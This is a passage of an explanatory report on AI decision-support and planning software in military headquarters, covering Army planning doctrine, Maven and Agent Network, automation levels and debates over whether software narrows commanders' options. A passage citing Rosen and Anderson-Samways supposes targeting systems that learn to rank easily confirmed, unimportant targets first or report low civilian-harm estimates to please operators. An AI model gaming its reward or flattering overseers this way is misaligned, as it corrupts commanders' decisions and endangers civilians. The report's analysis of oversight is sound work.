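# Automated planning and human judgement in military command

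## How a headquarters plans, and where software enters

Automated planning in military command means using software for part of the work that officers do before and during an operation, such as merging reports about the enemy, working out what friendly units can do, drafting and comparing plans, and writing orders. Most of this software consists of decision-support systems, which give a person analyses, predictions or recommendations and leave the formal decision to that person. Armies have had computer simulations and digital maps for decades. More recently, language models, which are programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce new text, have become able to draft a plan or an order in minutes.

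Commanders want planning software because reports arrive faster than anyone can read them. Critics worry that the software may simplify a problem by dropping possibilities that nobody in the headquarters then sees. Both concern changes to an existing planning procedure, and the US Army publishes its own in detail.

### What the commander decides and what the staff does

A brigade is a formation of roughly three to five thousand soldiers. Its commander, normally a colonel, has a staff with sections for intelligence, operations, supply, artillery, engineering and other functions. According to an essay on headquarters design in War on the Rocks, staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the information that bears on an operation, so each section handles part of it.

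The U.S. Army's manual on command and control, *Mission Command* (2019), gives command to an individual, not to a headquarters. The commander may delegate authority but still answers for the result. In the manual's sense, deciding includes knowing whether and when to decide, as well as picking a plan.

The Army separates command from control, a distinction that matters a good deal for software. It classes command as "more art than science" because command depends on intangibles that call for judgement. Control means regulating forces to carry out what the commander wants, and the Army considers it "more science than art" because it rests on things people can measure, such as how fast a column moves, how much fuel it burns, and what a given weapon does to a given target. Officers usually shorten this to "the art of command" and "the science of control", phrases that *AI Command and Staff*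 (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) quotes from the doctrine.

The science and the art overlap, which makes it hard to give one to machines and leave the other to people. The U.S. Army concedes that control takes some art too, since a commander has to judge how capable a particular subordinate is and how much will go wrong. It also lists ethical and legal considerations, along with movement rates and supply consumption, among the factors that constrain a unit and belong to control. Few people would treat the law of armed conflict as something to calculate the way they calculate fuel.

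Under the U.S. Army's *ADP 5-0* (2012), the manual on how operations run from planning to assessment, the commander drives the process and the staff helps the commander understand situations and make and implement decisions. The Army has since replaced that edition but kept this division of roles. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, who served on a brigade staff and wrote about it for the Modern War Institute at West Point, give the current formula as "commander driven and staff supported". They take this to mean that the commander is responsible for the framing, deciding what the problem is, what counts as success and which risks are acceptable, while the staff prepares the supporting estimates, comparisons and written orders.

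### From a mission to an order in seven steps

The Army's standard procedure is the Military Decision Making Process. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (Kase, Hung and colleagues, 2022) describes its seven steps. In an invented example, a division orders one of its brigades to cross a river within 72 hours and take a road junction on the far side, so that a second brigade can drive through. There are three possible crossing sites, and the engineers have enough equipment for one floating bridge and a few rafts.

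The first step is receipt of mission. The headquarters alerts its staff, collects the maps and documents, and works out how much time is available. By an Army rule of thumb, it may use a third of that time for its own planning and must leave the rest for subordinate units to make their plans, which gives the brigade 24 hours. It sends its battalions a short warning order at once so that they can begin moving fuel and boats.

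In step two, mission analysis, the staff reads the division's order closely to identify its tasks. The order states some of them, such as taking the junction, but the staff has to infer others, such as clearing mines from the near bank and keeping traffic off the one good road. The staff also writes down its assumptions, for instance that the river will not rise. Meanwhile, each section keeps a running estimate, which is a continuously updated assessment of the situation from the viewpoint of its own speciality. The essay in War on the Rocks treats the running estimate as the basic unit of staff work, which a section uses to turn raw information into a judgement that a commander can use. For example, a section might use the width of the river and the speed of the current to conclude, "We can bridge the northern or the central site in six hours, and the southern site not at all."

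Around this point the commander gives an initial commander's intent, a short statement of what the operation is for and what the situation should look like when it ends. For the river, the intent might be that the division needs a crossing that can carry tanks by dawn on the third day, and that a damaged bridge is better than a late one. Intent lets subordinates act sensibly when the plan fails. A battalion that finds the southern ford unexpectedly dry can use it without waiting for a new order, because its officers know what the crossing is for.

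In step three, the staff develops courses of action, which are candidate plans that set out who does what, where, when and with which forces. The staff might propose a daylight assault in the north behind heavy artillery fire, a feint in the north with the real crossing at the centre by night, and an infantry landing by boat in the south, followed by a bridge at the centre. The staff then screens each plan against limits of time, space and resources. A plan that needs two bridges at once fails this screening, and the commander may never hear of it.

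This report calls that kind of loss pruning, which means discarding candidate plans or hypotheses before the person who decides has seen them. Headquarters pruned long before they had computers. The courses of action that reach the decider are called the option set. When software takes over part of this work, it is therefore fair to compare it with a tired staff at two in the morning, which also leaves things out, rather than with a commander who sees every possibility.

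Step four is analysis, or wargaming. The staff plays each plan through move by move, usually with an intelligence officer acting for the enemy. Here the staff finds that the southern landing would leave the infantry on the far bank without tanks for five hours, so it changes the plan and plays it again. Kase and colleagues describe this as a loop in which planners evaluate and modify courses of action until one or more stand out.

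In step five the staff compares the remaining plans against criteria such as speed, expected casualties and risk to the bridge. The assault in the north is fastest, but the night crossing is expected to lose fewer lives. Which of them ranks higher depends on how much weight speed gets against casualties, and that can't be determined by measuring the river. In step six the staff recommends a plan, and the commander approves it, alters it, or tells the staff to plan again. In step seven the staff turns the decision into an operations order, with timelines, routes, artillery tasks and a table that shows which unit does what in which hour.

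Kase and colleagues complain that the whole process takes too long and that its assumptions are rigid. Officers often express this complaint through another model, the observe-orient-decide-act loop of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. Each side in a fight observes what is happening, orients itself (fits the observations into what it already believes and expects), decides, acts, and then observes what its action has changed. A side that completes the loop faster can leave the other reacting to a situation that no longer exists. Companies that sell planning software rely heavily on this argument. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post for the firm Scale AI, argue that the American loop is "breaking under the weight of data", and offer one product for observing and another for deciding. Boyd, however, considered orienting the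 most important step. If a side has misread its situation, going faster only brings it to the wrong action sooner.

### Where software enters

Software enters before the first step of planning, at detection. Image-recognition models mark what look like vehicles or launchers in drone video and satellite pictures. Sensor fusion then combines reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate of what is there. Suppose a drone films three vehicles in a wood by the northern site, a radio intercept places an artillery headquarters two kilometres away, and a radar has tracked shells from somewhere between. Those reports may describe one battery or two. If the software merges them into one, the intelligence section's running estimate and every later wargame will start from one battery.

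Running estimates suit software because much of the work is recalculation. When the engineers move the bridge to the central site, every route, fuel figure and arrival time changes. A program can redo them all much faster than a clerk can.

The three captains' account for the Modern War Institute is unusually concrete about the steps after that. Their brigade, from the 101st Airborne Division, used AI tools throughout a large exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. At receipt of mission, they fed the division's order to a tool that pulled out tasks, constraints and deadlines. Another tool drafted parts of the mission analysis. The brigade's executive officer had a model generate awkward questions and took them into a staff meeting. One was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early.

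The use they recommend most strongly is in step seven. The lead planner stood at a map and talked through the whole operation for about twenty minutes, with other officers adding detail, while software transcribed. The officers supplied the tactical idea, and half an hour later the software had turned what they said into a first draft of the order in the Army's prescribed format.

The drafts contained errors that their smooth prose made hard to notice. The captains report wrong unit names, invented labels for lines on the map, and march times that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. For a brigade crossing a river, an hour's error could leave infantry on the far bank with no bridge behind them. The captains write that the section chiefs caught the mistakes because they treated every output as unchecked. This account comes from three participants who think the experiment went well, and it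 covers one exercise on a working network, with no second brigade for comparison. It is therefore better evidence of what a staff can do with such tools than of what a typical staff will do.

The brigade kept software out of course-of-action development; the planner, the commander and the operations officer built the plans by hand. The captains call this the most important finding of the exercise, but it was a choice, and others have chosen differently. In a trial at Nellis Air Force Base, described in the War on the Rocks essay, software generated the courses of action. Tadross and Jonker propose a future use in which agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks on a user's behalf, run thousands of simulations overnight to test candidate plans. This would put software into steps four and five as well.

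### Maven Smart System and Agent Network

The most widely used American system is Maven Smart System, whose main contractor is the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the official history to a House subcommittee in May (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He said analysts had been spending sixteen-hour days watching video feeds, and better image recognition helped less than the engineers had hoped as long as the results went into a workflow of slides and eight disconnected screens. Maven therefore became a platform that puts the feeds in one place.

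According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, which is based on Palantir's public demonstrations, Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. It draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and places that commanders have put off limits. A component called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender then proposes which aircraft or other weapon, with which munition, should go to each target. Maven therefore covers detection and data fusion, and for strikes it also contributes substantially to the choice between plans. Palantir says that the software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by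 Newsmax.

James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told a conference on 22 September that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000, an increase he linked to the war with Iran (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Published counts are inconsistent (Tom's Hardware gave "more than 20,000 active users" in the spring), perhaps because some measure accounts and others regular use. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, the Pentagon now also uses the system for logistics, force readiness and budgeting data.

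In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September 2026. That status would give Maven a stable line in the defence budget. Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the move as an instruction rather than a completed change.

Agent Network is newer and more directly concerned with planning. The Pentagon announced it on 25 June 2026. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* (the department is the Department of Defense, renamed by the Trump administration), officials describe AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the findings into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds". Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, supply technology for it, and the commands for the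 Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the agents are meant to recommend courses of action under human supervision. The announcement consists largely of promises, including one to test and evaluate the network during development and fielding, and gives no results.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the levels between

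Officials stress that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". They are classing it as a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon, which the Pentagon's directive on the subject defines as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by a human operator. A decision-support system gives its output to a person, and nothing happens until that person acts. The distinction matters for law and responsibility, but the decision-support category is broad, ranging from a digital map to a finished plan that needs only a signature.

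Engineers have a finer instrument. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, gave a scale of ten levels that is still the standard reference. Applied to the river crossing, it looks like this:

| Level | What the computer does | At the river |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The staff plans with map and pencil |
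| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | The screen lists every workable crossing plan |
| 3 | Narrows the selection to a few | The screen shows three plans |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | The screen shows the night crossing at the centre |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The orders go out when the commander presses a button |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The orders go out in ten minutes unless the commander objects |
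| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The orders go out and the commander gets a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The commander learns of the orders by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines | The commander may or may not get a notice |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The brigade crosses |

The same paper divides any task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated at one stage and much less so at another. Maven automates much of the first two stages, makes suggestions at the third, and, according to Palantir, leaves the approval of targets to people. An autonomous weapon is highly automated at all four stages.

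The commander decides at both level 3 and level 4, but the task differs. At level 3, the commander can compare three crossing plans side by side, see that the choice is between a fast crossing with heavy casualties and a slow one with fewer, and perhaps notice that none of the plans crosses in the south. At level 4, the commander sees a single plan and has to judge whether anything is wrong with it. To do that well, the commander has to recall alternatives from memory or send the staff to find some while time is short.

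Level 2, where the computer offers every option, is hardly possible in planning. A computer can list every runway within range of an aircraft, but not every way for a brigade to cross a river, because there are too many combinations of site, hour, unit, route and deception. A tool that shows a commander whole plans has therefore already left others out, whether it shows five or one. The Pentagon's assurance that commanders "remain in charge of every decision" is compatible with every level from 1 to 5, so it doesn't specify how many plans a commander will see or what eliminated the others.

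## Three views of what automated planning does to command

Nearly all the officers who test planning software, the companies that sell it and the critics who warn against it want a human commander to make the final decision. They disagree about how much is left to decide by the time the commander sees the software's output.

The disagreement exists within the US armed forces too. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa that troops have to be very careful about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). When the agency asked about this, a Pentagon official spoke of finding targets faster and so speeding up strikes. Melissa Johnson, who runs acquisition for Bradley's command, talked about relieving people of mundane work.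 Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told the agency that both descriptions of military AI are true. One command can therefore provide examples for all three views below, and people disagree partly about which examples are typical.

### Software gives commanders more options and more time

The case for wider use of automated planning begins with the limits of human planners. *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), lists mistakes that commanders made despite large staffs and careful procedures, including the Gallipoli campaign, NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2015 American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz. People tire, lose track of which file is current, and miss patterns in long streams of reports. Software doesn't need sleep or wear down under stress, and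 it can process far more information in the same time.

Much of their evidence concerns paperwork. At nearly every command they visited, someone joked that Microsoft Office was the primary weapon system. Air planners have built their target lists in spreadsheets and slides, and the copies at different headquarters stop matching. An out-of-date copy can get people killed, for instance if it still lists a building that friendly troops have since occupied. Artillery units report their ammunition in a format with a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, so the officers who plan resupply work from doubtful figures.

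Their most ambitious proposal concerns the joint air tasking cycle, the 72-hour process American forces use to plan a day of air strikes. Planners match each target to a weapon, the weapon to an aircraft and the aircraft to a crew, and then add tankers, escorts and radio frequencies. The target list closes 36 hours before the day of flying begins. If the commander then wants two dozen different targets hit the next day, planners have to pull aircraft from other missions, and each change leaves a gap that upsets a refuelling plan somewhere else. Except in the simplest cases, people can't work through these changes in time, so the new targets wait three or four days. One of the two researchers saw this delay repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

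Delivery companies solve a similar problem every day when they fit an urgent parcel into a full schedule. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think that comparable software could reallocate the aircraft in minutes and show planners several ways to fit the new targets in. They estimate that the allocation stage, with human review, might take a few hours instead of the current 12 to 18. A commander in Franks's position could then change his mind a day before the strike, which Franks couldn't do. This is an example of what advocates mean by more options.

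Their confidence comes largely from the XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters that by 2022 was using Maven to do targeting work with 20 people. The same work had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. Sensors and networks also changed over those nineteen years, so the ratio doesn't isolate AI's contribution. The corps also took time to get there, since its first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well.

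The Air Force officers who run the planning trials at Nellis make the bolder claim that software finds plans people would never have had time to draw up. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force public-affairs article, quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who oversees the development of these tools. Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions. Each approach carries its own risks and needs its own mix of refuelling, reconnaissance, cyber support and attacks on air defences. A machine can work out and time many of these combinations, so the commander can keep several open as the situation develops and carry out only some. In one of the 2025 trials, on matching weapons to targets, software generated thirty times as many options as human-only teams, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle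 Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025).

On this reasoning, a commander loses an option when nobody has time to work it out, just as when somebody discards it. Critics who worry about lost options should therefore also count those lost because people plan slowly.

In March 2026, while American forces were bombing Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds, so that leaders can "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy can react. He added that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) notes that he named no particular system. Cooper also reported that more than 5,500 targets had been hit, which measures the pace of the campaign but not the quality of the decisions.

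These advocates concede that the tools have limits. One participant in the Nellis trials called some of the machine's plans "about 80% solutions", useful as a starting point, and the organisers had to add bad weather by hand because the simulation couldn't handle it fully. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite studies in which people who hand more of their thinking to AI tools score lower on critical thinking. They expect some officers to stop cross-checking, assuming the software has done it, and note that image classifiers can give a wrong answer with high confidence. They propose narrow jobs for language models, such as preparing a version of an order that is safe to release to allies, and their proposal does not cover the opening stage of the air cycle, in which commanders set objectives.

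The air and resupply systems they describe don't exist yet, and they expect data to be a bigger obstacle than programming. In their example, a scheduling tool finds two available F-35s and two available pilots for a strike with a particular missile. The tool can't check whether the pilots are currently qualified to fire that missile because the squadron keeps those records itself, so someone has to call and ask.

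The case depends on the software's plans adding to those a staff would have thought of, rather than replacing them, and on the commander getting the hours saved. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves worry about the second assumption, because leaders who see a machine produce answers in seconds may allow less time and fewer people for the judgements that machines have not sped up.

### Software settles the choice before the commander sees it

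To cut through noise, a program has to treat some reports as noise, and any report that it misjudges disappears with the rest. Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, starts from this point. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, gives that name to workflows in which software determines which options reach the commander at all. (Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency in an emergency ward.)

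He distinguishes this from automation bias, which means following a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. The river crossing shows the difference. Suppose the planning software has an old survey in which the southern ford is too deep for vehicles, but the ford is now dry.

In one version of the story, the commander sees three plans, one of which is to cross in the south, and a scout's report that the ford is dry. The software ranks the southern plan last, and the commander accepts the ranking. This is automation bias, because the commander had the evidence but gave it too little weight.

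In another version, the software screens out the southern site before it drafts any plans. The commander receives two plans, questions both hard and picks the better one. The commander has still lost the best crossing, without trusting the software too much on anything visible. Training officers to be more sceptical would help in the first story, but here nothing on the screen gives them a reason for doubt. Talbert argues that rules about delegation don't help either, because they settle who may decide and rest on the assumption that whoever decides can see the options.

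Talbert's historical examples are less clear-cut than his definition. In 2003, crews of the Patriot air-defence missile trusted automated threat classifications over contradicting human observations, which contributed to two friendly aircraft being shot down. Talbert doesn't count this as a triage trap, because the crews had the contrary evidence in front of them. He sees a closer match in press reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, whose operators reportedly spent little time on each target it proposed. Alternatives either never reached the operators or reached them when they had no time to consider them. He acknowledges that the reporting is politically contested and says that his argument doesn't depend on it.

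Talbert's most instructive example is a small one from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's software was watching a hotel's surveillance cameras for members of the opposing team. One of them left by a side exit with his head down, wearing a simple disguise. He matched none of the patterns that the software had learned, so it ranked that camera's feed below others with stronger matches. Later, data from another sensor suggested that he had gone. An analyst rewound the recording by hand and recognised him by his slightly uneven walk. Nothing had malfunctioned, and the analysts only went back to the right camera because of the other sensor. Talbert offers this as an illustration rather than proof, because he has defined the failure precisely but can't say how often it happens.

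He also does not put most of the blame on software. He thinks that people will approve whatever appears first if a headquarters rewards speed and treats hesitation as a fault, and that "The AI already checked that" is one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. He accepts that machines may have to act faster than people against incoming missiles or drone swarms, and he praises Air Force tools that direct human attention to the right evidence. But he wants deliberate delay before decisions that nobody can reverse.

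In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways find the same problem in the Pentagon's rules. Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They think this gap rests on the false presumption that a system which only shapes a decision leaves human judgement intact. In their view, such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

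They describe an invented case in which everybody behaves well. An analyst asks for targets and receives a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each. The analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. Then the target prepares to move, so the analyst asks again, this time allowing only aircraft already overhead. The new option involves a larger blast, so an officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer weigh the chance that the target escapes against the greater risk to civilians. By the time they begin this discussion, which would be hard to fault, the software has already merged the intelligence, ranked the targets, paired aircraft with munitions and estimated the harm, and any mistakes it made affect the options they are weighing.

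Some of those errors would be hard to spot. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that developers might unintentionally reward a system for confirmed targets, so that it learns to put easily confirmed, unimportant targets first. Every target on the resulting list would be genuine, and only the order would be wrong. A system might also give low estimates of civilian harm because its operators like to see them. Researchers have observed these types of failure in experiments with advanced models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways infer that such failures could plausibly occur in military use, but cite no case in which one did. They accept that this software can give decisive advantages against a strong opponent, and they recommend testing, training and a named person accountable for each engagement rather than a ban.

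The assumptions may be built in before any particular operation begins. Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, makes this argument about the law of armed conflict in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025). Developers have to define what a threat looks like, and their definition can be too narrow. In Talbert's exercise, an uneven walk helped a human analyst find the right man. Greipl points out that software that tracks how people walk may flag a disabled civilian as a threat, because few people in its training data moved that way. If the officer reviewing the alert has the same idea of how a civilian moves, nobody will notice the mistake. She still thinks the technology could help protect civilians, mostly in decisions above the tactical level.

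Staffs also rule out plans, as the brigade did with every plan that needed two bridges. But the commander can ask a staff planner what was left out and why, and a planner who did the work will usually know. Wilcox and Metcalf base their objection on that knowledge.

They are defending mission command, the American practice in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and trusts them to work out how. It also requires a shared understanding of the operation and initiative within limits. Good staff officers, they write, "own" the problem, because a person will have to brief the plan and live with its consequences. If a battalion radios that the southern ford is dry and asks to cross there, an officer who helped build the plan remembers why the staff rejected the southern route and can tell at once whether the reason still holds. An officer who only approved a finished draft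 may have ten minutes to reconstruct that reason before answering.

Wilcox and Metcalf open their article with a short piece of fiction about how software can narrow a commander's choice while leaving the decision formally hers. A lieutenant colonel in a command post in Europe has to decide whether to fire on what may be an incoming drone swarm. One program prompts her to authorise the shot and displays a countdown. Another has drafted strike orders, reassigned air defences and filled in a notification to NATO without being asked. A colleague remarks that the system was almost always right in training. On the ten-level automation scale of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens this is level 5, at which nothing happens until she approves. She can still refuse, but she would have to stop something that already seems to be under way. The story makes the worry concrete, but it can't show that real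 systems work like this.

Wilcox and Metcalf's least convincing argument is that generative models can't do the abductive reasoning that war calls for. By this they mean drawing inferences about a situation that has no precedent, which they think is beyond models that learn patterns from past data. They support the claim with War College exercises from July 2025 that they themselves call anecdotal. The software in those exercises ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have long since surpassed, and one model's failure is weak evidence that all such models are incapable by design. Their point about ownership doesn't depend on this claim, because a machine could write a brilliant plan that the staff would still be unable to adapt when conditions on the ground differed from those expected. They are content for software to assist with the science of control, which is a large part of a staff's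 daily work.

### Divide the work between software and people

If software is good at some parts of planning and harmful in others, it may be sensible to divide the work between people and software so that each can correct the other. Officers call this human-machine teaming, and the difficulty is deciding which parts to give to each.

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022), published in International Security, sets out the theory. Avi Goldfarb is a professor at the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay works on technology and conflict at Georgia Tech. They break a decision into four parts, which a Georgia Tech news release lists as data about the situation, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction covers any inference from the data, even about the present, so working out whether a grey shape in a satellite picture is a tank counts as prediction. Judgement means determining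 which action best serves one's goals and values.

The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* uses rain as an everyday example. A machine can forecast it, but a person has to decide whether avoiding the risk of getting wet is worth the bother of carrying an umbrella. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of rain is 30 per cent, carrying the umbrella causes 2 units of annoyance and getting soaked causes 10. Leaving the umbrella at home then causes an expected annoyance of 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is more than 2, so it is better to take it. For someone who minds getting wet only half as much, the expected annoyance is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so it is better to leave it. The two people make opposite choices from the same forecast, and neither is mistaken.

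The commander at the river faces a grimmer version of this choice. Suppose the software predicts that the northern assault will take eight hours and cause 60 casualties, and that the night crossing will take fourteen hours and cause 25. The northern plan saves six hours but causes 35 more casualties, so it is better only if saving an hour justifies about six more casualties. The software can calculate that ratio but can't determine whether the trade is justified, because that depends on what the second brigade will do on the far bank and on what the commander is prepared to take responsibility for.

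The rest of the argument comes from economics. When a product gets cheaper, people use more of it, and the things they need alongside it become more valuable. Cheap printers, for example, made paper more valuable. Machine learning has made predictions cheap to produce, and people need good data and clear judgement alongside them, so both become more valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war.

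Goldfarb and Lindsay point to firms such as Amazon and FedEx, which gained from AI because they had invested in data and had decided deliberately what to predict and how to use the predictions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite some of the same firms as proof that scheduling tools for the armed forces are within reach. Goldfarb and Lindsay are more cautious, because war may not supply the data or the agreed aims that these firms have. Each side seems right about a different part of the job. Better record-keeping can supply data about one's own forces, such as ammunition stocks and pilot qualifications, but it won't reveal the intentions of an enemy commander who is trying to conceal them.

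One objection to this scheme is that prediction and judgement don't stay separate. An article for the nuclear-policy network of CSIS, a Washington think tank, predicts that the line between machines that analyse information and people who use it to make decisions will become increasingly blurred. In the river example, software that reports a crossing site as "passable" has applied some threshold, perhaps a 5 per cent chance of losing the bridge or perhaps 20 per cent. How much risk to run with the only bridge is a command decision, but a programmer may have made it two years earlier. Goldfarb and Lindsay's division still helps a headquarters know what to look for, but somebody has to identify the judgements hidden in the predictions.

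The three captains who wrote for the Modern War Institute worked out a practical version at Fort Polk. They used software for five functions where the labour was heavy and mostly clerical. It extracted tasks, drafted the mission analysis, wrote up the spoken plan, generated hard questions, and produced the timelines, task tables and follow-on orders, redrafting them whenever the plan changed. In most headquarters, that redrafting takes a disproportionate amount of effort.

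Their brigade published a complete warning order within an hour of receiving its mission. It then wrote three full operations orders in about 23 hours each, which left its battalions two-thirds of the available time. The captains say that "cognitive time" mattered more than the orders themselves. By this they mean the hours in which the commander and staff could understand the problem, picture the fight and decide which risks to accept. They don't report how many of those hours the commander spent thinking. They also say that most brigades are slower, but they give no comparison figure.

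The captains did not let software determine the commander's intent, choose the decisive operation, authorise fires, accept risk or sign orders. They also built the courses of action by hand, because they think machines lack the tactical imagination and feel for terrain that this takes. Better machines could weaken that reason. The captains regard accepting risk, however, as what the Army commissions officers to do, and better software would not change that.

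They warn that their tools ran on an open, unclassified network that nobody was attacking. They also think that a brigade that adopts such tools without version control and named people to check each product is worse off than a brigade with no AI.

The War on the Rocks essay on headquarters design extends the division of labour to the size of the staff. If software can now do much of the analysis that large staffs exist to share out, such as synthesising intelligence and keeping running estimates current, a headquarters needs fewer people to produce information. The essay proposes making the deepest cuts there and largely keeping the staff who coordinate the information and answer for it. It recommends the smallest cuts among people with the experience to challenge the analysis.

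A headquarters with fewer sections would need less coordination. According to the essay, each new speciality, such as cyber or space, adds expertise but also has to fit in with every existing section. Six sections make 15 pairs that may need to coordinate, and eight make 28. A small headquarters also needs less equipment and gives off fewer radio signals, so it is harder for drones and long-range missiles to find. US Army planners are already redesigning command posts around this lesson from Ukraine.

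The essay acknowledges that spare people help a headquarters survive a cut cable or the loss of a section chief in the middle of a crisis. It also warns that officers may come to trust polished analysis they didn't build, and that staff who never plan by hand may be unable to do so when the network fails. It therefore calls for a trial in one designated headquarters before anyone reorganises the rest.

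People who favour dividing the work disagree about where to divide it. The captains drew up courses of action themselves, whereas in the smaller headquarters that the essay envisages, software could draft them and officers would question the drafts. That is close to the arrangement that worries Wilcox and Metcalf. The essay also relies on experts without settling where the next generation of them would come from. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that officers develop judgement by exercising it throughout their careers, and many of today's experienced planners presumably learned by doing the routine analysis that a smaller staff would hand to machines.

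Goldfarb and Lindsay give a further reason to doubt that staffs will shrink. They expect military organisations that adopt AI to become more complex, because someone has to manage the data and judgement it requires, and they expect enemies to attack both, according to the abstract reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022). Lindsay (2023) adds that armed forces will probably adopt more formal procedures to make automated systems work, which may unintentionally create unmanageable administrative complexity. The CSET researchers' plan fits this forecast, since they want the Pentagon to pay for teams at the major commands to handle data and evaluation. Both predictions can come true if the forward headquarters gets smaller while the organisation behind it grows. That might still be worthwhile for the people within range of enemy missiles, but it wouldn't cut many posts overall.

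### Five questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as whether an officer may ever let a machine decide which risks to accept. Most of it is about five questions that evidence can help answer.

1. Which kinds of uncertainty can software reduce? Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco draw their examples mainly from facts about friendly forces, whereas Goldfarb and Lindsay have in mind an enemy who hides and lies.

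2. Do generated plans widen the option set or narrow it? Ohlund counts the plans that the machine produces, and Talbert asks about the ones that are missing. A thousand routes for one bomber may be a thousand real choices or a single idea with small variations.

3. Do officers defer to the machine's advice? Any division of labour relies on people who catch the machine's errors. The section chiefs at Fort Polk caught theirs, while a team at the War College clung to a flawed plan.

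4. Does faster planning leave time for judgement? The captains believe that they gained thinking time. Superiors who know that a plan takes an hour may instead ask for it in an hour, or for six plans in a day.

5. Do the safeguards work? Nearly everyone in the debate proposes some mixture of training, interface design and rules. If these reliably make officers look for what the software left out, the case for wider use becomes much stronger. If people under pressure merely go through the motions, as Talbert fears they might, then keeping a human in charge of the final decision protects much less than it promises.

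## Which kinds of uncertainty software can reduce

The commander at the river faces four kinds of uncertainty: what is where now, how physical processes will turn out, what the enemy intends and how it will adapt in response, and what the brigade's own goals should be. Data can reduce each kind to some extent, but each needs different data.

A scout could establish whether an enemy battery is in the wood by the northern site. More sensors, closer sensors and more frequent reports all reduce this kind of uncertainty, including uncertainty about the brigade's own units. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that commanders struggle to get accurate data even about their own forces, because units with poor communications may not transmit their position or status correctly.

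Fuel consumption, weather and the share of shells that hit a target follow physical laws, so measurements from earlier marches, storms and test firings help predict new ones. Probasco and colleagues consider weather close to the best case for prediction. Forecasters have good physics and enormous records of the same atmosphere, yet their forecasts are reliable only a week or so ahead. Some uncertainty also remains however much anyone measures. If a gun hits with 60 per cent of its shells, another thousand test firings will give a more precise estimate of that rate but won't show whether the next shell will hit. A commander can often accept that uncertainty, because fifty shells will usually produce between 23 and 37 hits.

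The planning trials at Nellis mostly tested physical problems of this kind. The software did far better than human planners on viability, which covers limits such as fuel and the mix of aircraft. But according to War on the Rocks, the vendor had cleaned up the spreadsheets and put the written material into usable form before the software began.

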